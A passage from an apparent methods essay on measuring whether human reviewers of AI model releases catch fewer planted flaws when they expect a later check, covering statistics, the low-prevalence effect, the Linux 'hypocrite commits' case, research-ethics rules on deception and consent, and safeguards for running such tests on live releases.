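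The effect may differ between companies, because one company may make its reviewers feel judged while another never tells them what they missed. If the average effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of five points, the chance of detecting it in their combined results falls to about 70% at best. Adding companies then helps more than adding reviewers to the teams already taking part.

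For a meta-analysis, each company needs to share only its estimate of $\Delta$ and the standard error, not its transcripts or flaws. The companies have to agree in advance on the messages, the scoring and the main outcome, and to publish every result. If only those with reassuring results published them, the combined estimate would be misleading.

The online guide *sample size justification* suggests that a team unable to collect enough data to reach a conclusion can still collect what it can, draw no inferences and save the data for a future meta-analysis. Lakens notes that in most cases only a meta-analysis has enough power to rule out very small effects.

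## Realism and ethics when the test runs on real reviews

If reviewers behaved differently in tests than at work, even results pooled from many companies would be poor evidence about ordinary reviews. Results are more likely to apply to live releases if the test closely resembles one. But in a realistic test, planted errors could affect a decision about a real model, and reviewers may be misinformed about who else checks their work.

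### From an hour in a laboratory to days at work

Cymek paid volunteers €20 to search images for about an hour, and 33 of the 60 people in the blinded experiment were students. A red-teamer, by contrast, may spend days on one model, alongside colleagues who will remember how it went.

Expertise could make $\Delta$ harder to see, because experienced reviewers know what the later stages are good at. If they hear that a colleague will recheck everything, they might stop verifying scores and spend the time on transcripts. Their catch rate could then fall by 20 percentage points for mistaken scores and rise by 20 for hidden lies. If there were equal numbers of each, the average wouldn't change. So the company should measure the catch rate for each kind of flaw separately, though a small team will get only rough figures.

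A good reputation can make reviewers less careful as well as more careful. Reviewers known to be thorough have more to lose from an embarrassing miss, but their colleagues may recheck their work only lightly, and the reviewers may know this.

A reviewer who finds a seeded flaw may mention it to officemates before they have reached it. Suppose such tips cover one in six of the seeded flaws, and everyone who gets a tip catches the flaw, whichever message they received. A true ten-point drop in the detection rate would then look like a drop of about eight. A first checker might also tell the second what to look for, and the check would no longer be blinded. The experimenters can hand out all the packages on the same day and ask people not to discuss them that week, but they can't enforce that request.

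In a live review, reviewers can use the time they save on one transcript for other urgent work. A fixed three-hour session removes much of the temptation to rush, because someone who skips half the logs still has to stay until the end. Telling reviewers that they have "up to three hours" and can return to other work when they finish would restore that temptation.

The feeling of being watched may be the hardest difference to remove. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Gillham, 2023) quotes two of the researchers who had people inspect circuit boards after a robot. Linda Onnasch expected motivation to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring than in their 90-minute experiment. Cymek wanted to repeat the test in real workplaces with skilled workers. Onnasch's expectation is plausible, but it is only a prediction, and it concerns people who check second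 rather than people who expect a later check.

People get used to being recorded. If the review software logs which files reviewers open, and starts several months before the test, the logging won't seem like part of an experiment. The company can also see whether reviewers opened more files in the first weeks of logging than later.

### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

The protocol's packages contain about six seeded flaws per 60 items, or one in ten. Real flaws may be much rarer. In breast screening, for comparison, there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

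People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the best-known demonstration, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists many other tasks that show the effect. Radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

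*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other things, measured by $d'$, did not change reliably. But people needed much more evidence before reporting a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

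The effect on a catch rate can be large even if reviewers are just as able to detect flaws. Suppose sole checkers catch 60% of the seeded flaws and raise false alarms on 5% of sound items, which gives a $d'$ of 1.90. If they become more reluctant to report flaws in ordinary work, where flaws are rarer, and their false alarm rate falls to 2%, their catch rate falls to 44% with the same $d'$.

A company that took the 60% catch rate at face value would underestimate how many flaws its reviewers miss. If they report 120 real flaws a year, a catch rate of 60% implies that they missed 80, but at 44% they missed about 150.

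The difference between conditions may carry over to ordinary work better than the catch rates themselves. Suppose reviewers who expect a later check catch 50% of the seeded flaws in the test, again with false alarms on 5% of sound items. If their false alarm rate also falls to 2% in ordinary work, their catch rate falls to 34%, still ten points below the sole checkers' 44%.

This assumes that reviewers read everything and change only how readily they report flaws. They may instead decide that rare flaws aren't worth looking for. In the example of the brief with nine figures, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5% for a sole checker and 15% for one with a back-up. If one item in ten in the test package is flawed, the error rate falls between those thresholds, so a later check could make a big difference. If only one item in a hundred is flawed in ordinary work, neither checker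 has enough reason to look, so the later check makes no difference.

The laboratory figures may also exaggerate the problem for AI reviews. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results.

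Researchers haven't settled why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. But lapses of attention should lower $d'$, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop. Attention has more time to wander in a review lasting days than in any of the experiments on first checkers, which would matter if Dewis and colleagues are right.

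At a realistic rate, such as one flaw in a hundred items, a reviewer would have to read 600 items to encounter six flaws. At the protocol's pace, that would take 30 hours per condition instead of three. A quicker option is to give some reviewers, chosen at random, packages with only two of the six flaws. If they catch those two about as often as everyone else does, the number of planted flaws probably doesn't matter much within that range.

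Planting flaws could improve reviewing, and airports plant test images in baggage scans for the same reason, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Having two people search together did not help. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test images did no better than having each image screened twice.

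### When reviewers suspect a test

Reviewers who suspect a test may search harder, as some of the BMJ's reviewers did. If this happens in every condition, it hides part of the effect. Suppose that unsuspecting reviewers catch 60% of the flaws when they are the only checkers and 50% when they expect a later check, while suspicious reviewers catch 65% either way. If half of the reviewers in each condition are suspicious, the averages are 62.5% and 57.5%, so the measured drop is five points instead of ten.

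Suspicion can also exaggerate the effect. If the sole-checker message makes half of the sole checkers suspicious and nobody in the other conditions is suspicious, the drop appears to be 12.5 points.

Clumsily planted files give a test away. For example, a log with last night's date in a folder of month-old files is easier to spot than the flaw inside it. The experimenters should match the dates, formatting and naming style of the surrounding files, and have someone who doesn't know which items are fake try to pick them out.

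At the end of the study, reviewers can mark the items they think someone planted. If they mark the planted flaws much more often than the real errors they found, the planting was too obvious. Asking this after the first package would prompt reviewers to look for planted flaws in the other two.

### Simulated, copied and live reviews

A company can run the test on an invented review, on material from a finished review, or on the review of a model it is about to release.

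| | Simulated review | Copy of a past review | Live review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Invented model and results | Real transcripts and scores | Tests of the next release |
| Real errors already known | Nearly all | Those that later stages found | Few |
| Can the sole-checker message be true? | Yes | Yes | Only if the company drops later checks |
| What a miss costs | Nothing | Little, unless the company still uses the material | Possibly a great deal |
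| Main weakness | People treat it as an exercise | People may remember how the review ended | A planted flaw could affect the release |

A simulated review is useful for trying out the instructions and training the scorers, but it's poor for estimating $\Delta$ because a later check that protects nobody gives reviewers little reason to check less carefully.

Copies of past reviews are more convincing, and they contain real errors. Using only errors that a later stage found would avoid the need to plant any, but the original first checker missed those errors, so they are probably harder than average to catch, and catch rates would be too low. Reviewers who worked on the original review or have read about its outcome need different material.

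A live test cannot have an acceptable sole-checker condition, however carefully the errors are planted. In that condition, the company tells a reviewer that nobody else will check part of a coming release, which misleads the reviewer if it is false and removes a safeguard if it is true.

The company can still compare the blinded and judged conditions honestly, because a colleague rechecks the material in both. It can also add another colleague to the usual stages for randomly chosen packages. That measures the effect of one more check on people who already expect several. In the rope-pulling experiment, only the first two imagined partners made a difference, so finding no effect from an extra check wouldn't show that the first later check is harmless.

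It makes sense to run all three conditions on copied material first and then compare only the blinded and judged conditions live. If being judged raises the catch rate by nine points on copies and eight points on a live release, the company has some reason to trust the results about back-ups from the copies. If being judged instead lowers the live rate by two points, reviewers evidently treat the two kinds of work differently.

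### Three kinds of harm

A test on real reviews can mislead staff, weaken a safeguard on a model that is about to ship, or let a planted flaw affect a decision. Preventing one of these harms doesn't prevent the others. If the company tells reviewers that they are the only checkers while a colleague secretly rechecks everything, the model is as safe as before, but the company has lied to its staff. If it actually cancels the later check, what it told reviewers is true, but real flaws may reach the public. Even if the messages are honest and every check stays in place, someone may copy a planted refusal rate of 94% into the slides for the release meeting.

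### The "hypocrite commits"

In August 2020, a research group at the University of Minnesota tested the volunteers and professionals who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The group wrote small patches (proposed code changes) that appeared to fix a minor problem but would also introduce a hidden bug, and called them "hypocrite commits". In the talk *Trust and the Linux kernel*, Kroah-Hartman (2025), a leading maintainer, recounts that the group sent the patches under false identities, without consent, notice or ethics review.

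The group sent four patches. The maintainers accepted only one, which was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood the code. One maintainer suggested ways to improve a patch and never got an answer.

The group then submitted a paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, where four reviewers rated it among the top 5% of submissions. IEEE S&P (2021) acknowledged in a statement that one of them had briefly raised a possible ethical concern and that nobody had followed it up. After critics objected to the paper online, the conference's chairs asked the group to consult the university's ethics board. The board decided that the project was not research on human subjects, and the conference kept the paper. The conference's committee did not look closely at what the group had told the board until months later, when it concluded that the board had received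 too little detail about the experiment.

In April 2021, the same group sent more poor-quality patches. The university maintains that the group sent them in good faith, but by then the maintainers had little reason to assume so. Kroah-Hartman called for them to reject everything from the university, and 95 developers went back over 435 of its earlier patches. The researchers withdrew their paper before the conference could vote on retracting it. The department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The university had also promised ethics training for its staff, but according to Kroah-Hartman it had provided none by February 2022.

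The project misled the maintainers, took time they could have spent on real patches, and risked putting bugs into software that many people depend on, although none of the planted bugs ended up in it.

It also produced almost no knowledge. Kroah-Hartman credits the maintainers with catching every bad patch, but IEEE S&P noted that the maintainers rejected the three patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs. Even if all three rejections count as catches, the true catch rate could be as low as 29% with so small a sample. IEEE S&P thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as valuable scientifically, with much less potential for harm.

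The clean-up provided more evidence about ordinary review than the experiment did. Of the 435 earlier patches, 39 needed new fixes and later changes had already repaired another 25, so at least 64 faulty patches sent in good faith had passed review. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines*, written after the case, permit research on such public records without anyone's consent. They require developers' explicit agreement for experiments on them, because developers have agreed to receive only honest contributions. An AI company could also start by studying errors that its past reviews missed, though old records can't show what those reviewers would have caught if they had received a different message about later checks.

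### Rules on deception and consent

Cymek also deceived participants by telling them that their computer was connected to a partner's when it was not. But they had agreed to take part in an experiment, an ethics committee had approved it beforehand, Cymek debriefed them, and no patient was waiting for the results. Psychologists accept this kind of deception within limits.

#### The psychologists' code

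Under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. They must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. They must also protect students and subordinates from any penalty for declining to take part.

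Falsely telling reviewers that no one will check after them would be hard to justify under this code, because researchers can make the message true by drawing lots to decide which reviews get no later check. The strongest objection is that an honest alternative must also be effective, and reviewers who know about a study may be so careful that it finds nothing. That is a reason to tell reviewers less about the study, but it doesn't justify telling them something false about later checks.

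The code allows psychologists to study job effectiveness without consent if they expect no distress or harm, protect confidentiality and put nobody's employability at risk. A company could therefore give reviewers true messages without ever mentioning the experiment, which would produce the most natural behaviour of any option. However, the reviewers would learn about the experiment when the results came out, and the company would still need them to believe its next message.

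#### The Common Rule

The US Common Rule, which covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, normally requires informed consent. An ethics board can waive that requirement if the study poses minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell participants about the study afterwards.

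The rule also exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults. Researchers may use deception in these if participants agree in advance that they may be misled about the study's nature or purpose. But the researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find the procedure offensive or embarrassing. The judged condition might not meet this requirement, because a colleague sends reviewers a list of what they missed.

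A private company that measures its own reviewers for internal use is probably outside the Common Rule. But once companies pool and publish their results, their work looks much like the research the rule was written for, especially if a university runs the analysis. Michael Oakes, a senior research official at Minnesota, argued in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) that university departments should oversee computing experiments themselves, which supports the view that ethics boards are a poor fit for this kind of work. Yet Oakes agreed that the group behind the Linux experiment should have asked for permission.

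The plan should be reviewed before the experiment begins. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics rules. They describe a recurring complaint in the field that ethical evaluation often comes only after the research is over. Some interviewees also warned that too many rules lead people to fill in forms without thinking. For a test like this, a two-page plan and an hour discussing it with someone who can reject it may be more useful than a long questionnaire.

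#### The economists' objection

Experimental economists mostly refuse to deceive participants, arguing that experimenters share a reputation for honesty. People who learn that one experimenter lied may doubt true instructions in the next experiment, and the experimenters then no longer know what participants believe.

Psychologists reply that some questions can't be studied without deception, that debriefing repairs most of the damage, and that tests of whether deceived people behave differently in later experiments have given mixed results. These arguments are fairly strong for a university that recruits new students every year, but much weaker for a company with 12 reviewers, who will hear many more messages about later checks and have to act on them in real reviews.

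Most economists distinguish between lying and leaving something out. The test requires researchers to leave out which items are fake, but they don't need to lie to reviewers by saying that nobody will check their work when somebody will.

Employers run a similar test when they send staff fake phishing emails. In the discussion below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared these emails with the Linux patches. Another replied that someone senior has authorised the emails and that employees have usually accepted such monitoring in their terms of employment. That is a real difference, but a clause in an employment contract is weak evidence that a person agreed to an experiment on how careful they are.

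### Protecting staff and releases

#### Consent in advance

The protocol's instructions tell reviewers that errors nobody reports will stay in. That is true of real errors but not of seeded flaws, which the experimenters take out. Reviewers can agree to this beforehand if they receive a general notice some weeks before the first package:

> Over the next six months, some review packages may contain errors that the research team has planted. The team will remove them and will tell you which they were when the study ends. It will also vary who checks your work after you, and everything it tells you about those checks will be true. You can decline to have your results included. Your manager will not learn what you decided or how you did.

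Everyone gets the packages as part of their normal work, but the research team scores only the packages that went to people who agreed, so managers can't tell who declined.

The notice makes all reviewers a little suspicious, which probably shrinks the differences between conditions. A long test period helps, because reviewers are unlikely to stay alert for six months over three packages. The company also loses the results of reviewers who decline, who may be the ones who rely most on later checks.

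#### No use in performance ratings

The research team should store results under codes, and someone outside the company's management should hold the list that links codes to names. Managers should see only averages for the whole team. With 12 reviewers and six orders of conditions, each order has just two people, so a table of results by order would nearly identify them.

This protection removes one of the main reasons people are careful at work, the fear that a miss could hurt their careers. Being judged may therefore have a smaller effect in the test than in ordinary reviews. The company also can't act on what it learns about individuals. If one reviewer catches almost nothing, the company can train the whole team but can't single that person out.

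#### A custodian for the planted flaws

One person, who belongs to neither the review team nor the group that decides on the release, should be responsible for every seeded flaw. A study with 12 reviewers and three packages of six flaws puts 216 planted copies into circulation. A custodian who found and removed each one with 99% reliability would leave about two behind, so the removal shouldn't depend on anyone's attention. The custodian can instead:

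1. Lock the original files before anyone plants anything.
2. Plant flaws only in separate copies, and list each one.
3. Keep everything based on those copies, including summaries and slides, away from the people who decide on the release.
4. Transfer the reviewers' corrections of real errors to the originals.
5. Delete the copies and have a second person confirm that the release files match the originals, apart from those corrections.
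6. Sign a statement that no planted flaw remains before the sign-off meeting starts.

In a live review, it's safer to add whole fake items than to alter real ones. If a reviewer reads an altered transcript, the real one may go unread, and it could contain a flaw of its own. But some flaws can't be added as fake items, such as a skipped test category, which exists only as a gap in a real report. Those flaws should be planted in copied reviews.

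Reviewers also need a quick way to raise an alarm. A reviewer who finds a planted transcript in which the model helps with a weapon may reasonably want to stop the release or call an outside evaluator. The custodian should be reachable at any time to say whether such an item is real. Each answer reveals the test to one more reviewer, and the experimenters should record when that happens.

#### Full review of every release

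Every live release should get all its usual checks, regardless of what message a reviewer received or how well the first checkers did. This rules out a live sole-checker condition, which would give the most realistic measurement of $\Delta$.

The study can weaken a safeguard even if no check is missing. Twelve reviewers who spend three hours on each of three packages use 108 working hours. In the weeks before a release, those hours might come out of real red-teaming. The company should schedule the copied reviews for quieter weeks, although reviewers will then be under less pressure than they usually are when the review matters.

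#### Stopping and debriefing

The experimenters should decide beforehand what would end the study or suspend it. Reasonable triggers include:

- a planted flaw turns up outside the study's files
- the study delays a live review by more than a day
- a manager learns an individual's results
- a package turns out to contain a real error that affects a model already in use

None of these depends on $\Delta$, so applying them isn't the same as stopping as soon as the result looks good. But stopping early leaves a small team with even less data.

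When the last package is in, the research team should explain the whole study to everyone and offer each person their own results in private. Debriefing people as they finish would be kinder, but they would tell their colleagues. Athabasca University's *Principle H* explains that an older version of the psychologists' rules allowed researchers to delay a debriefing for scientific reasons if they made sure the delay did no harm.

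Reviewers should still be able to withdraw their data at that point, but withdrawals can distort the result. Suppose expecting a later check lowered the catch rate by 6 points for nine reviewers and by 22 points for the other three, an average of 10. If those three are embarrassed and withdraw, the average drop becomes 6 points. The experimenters can't stop them, but they can report how many people withdrew and let everyone decide whether to withdraw before seeing their own results.
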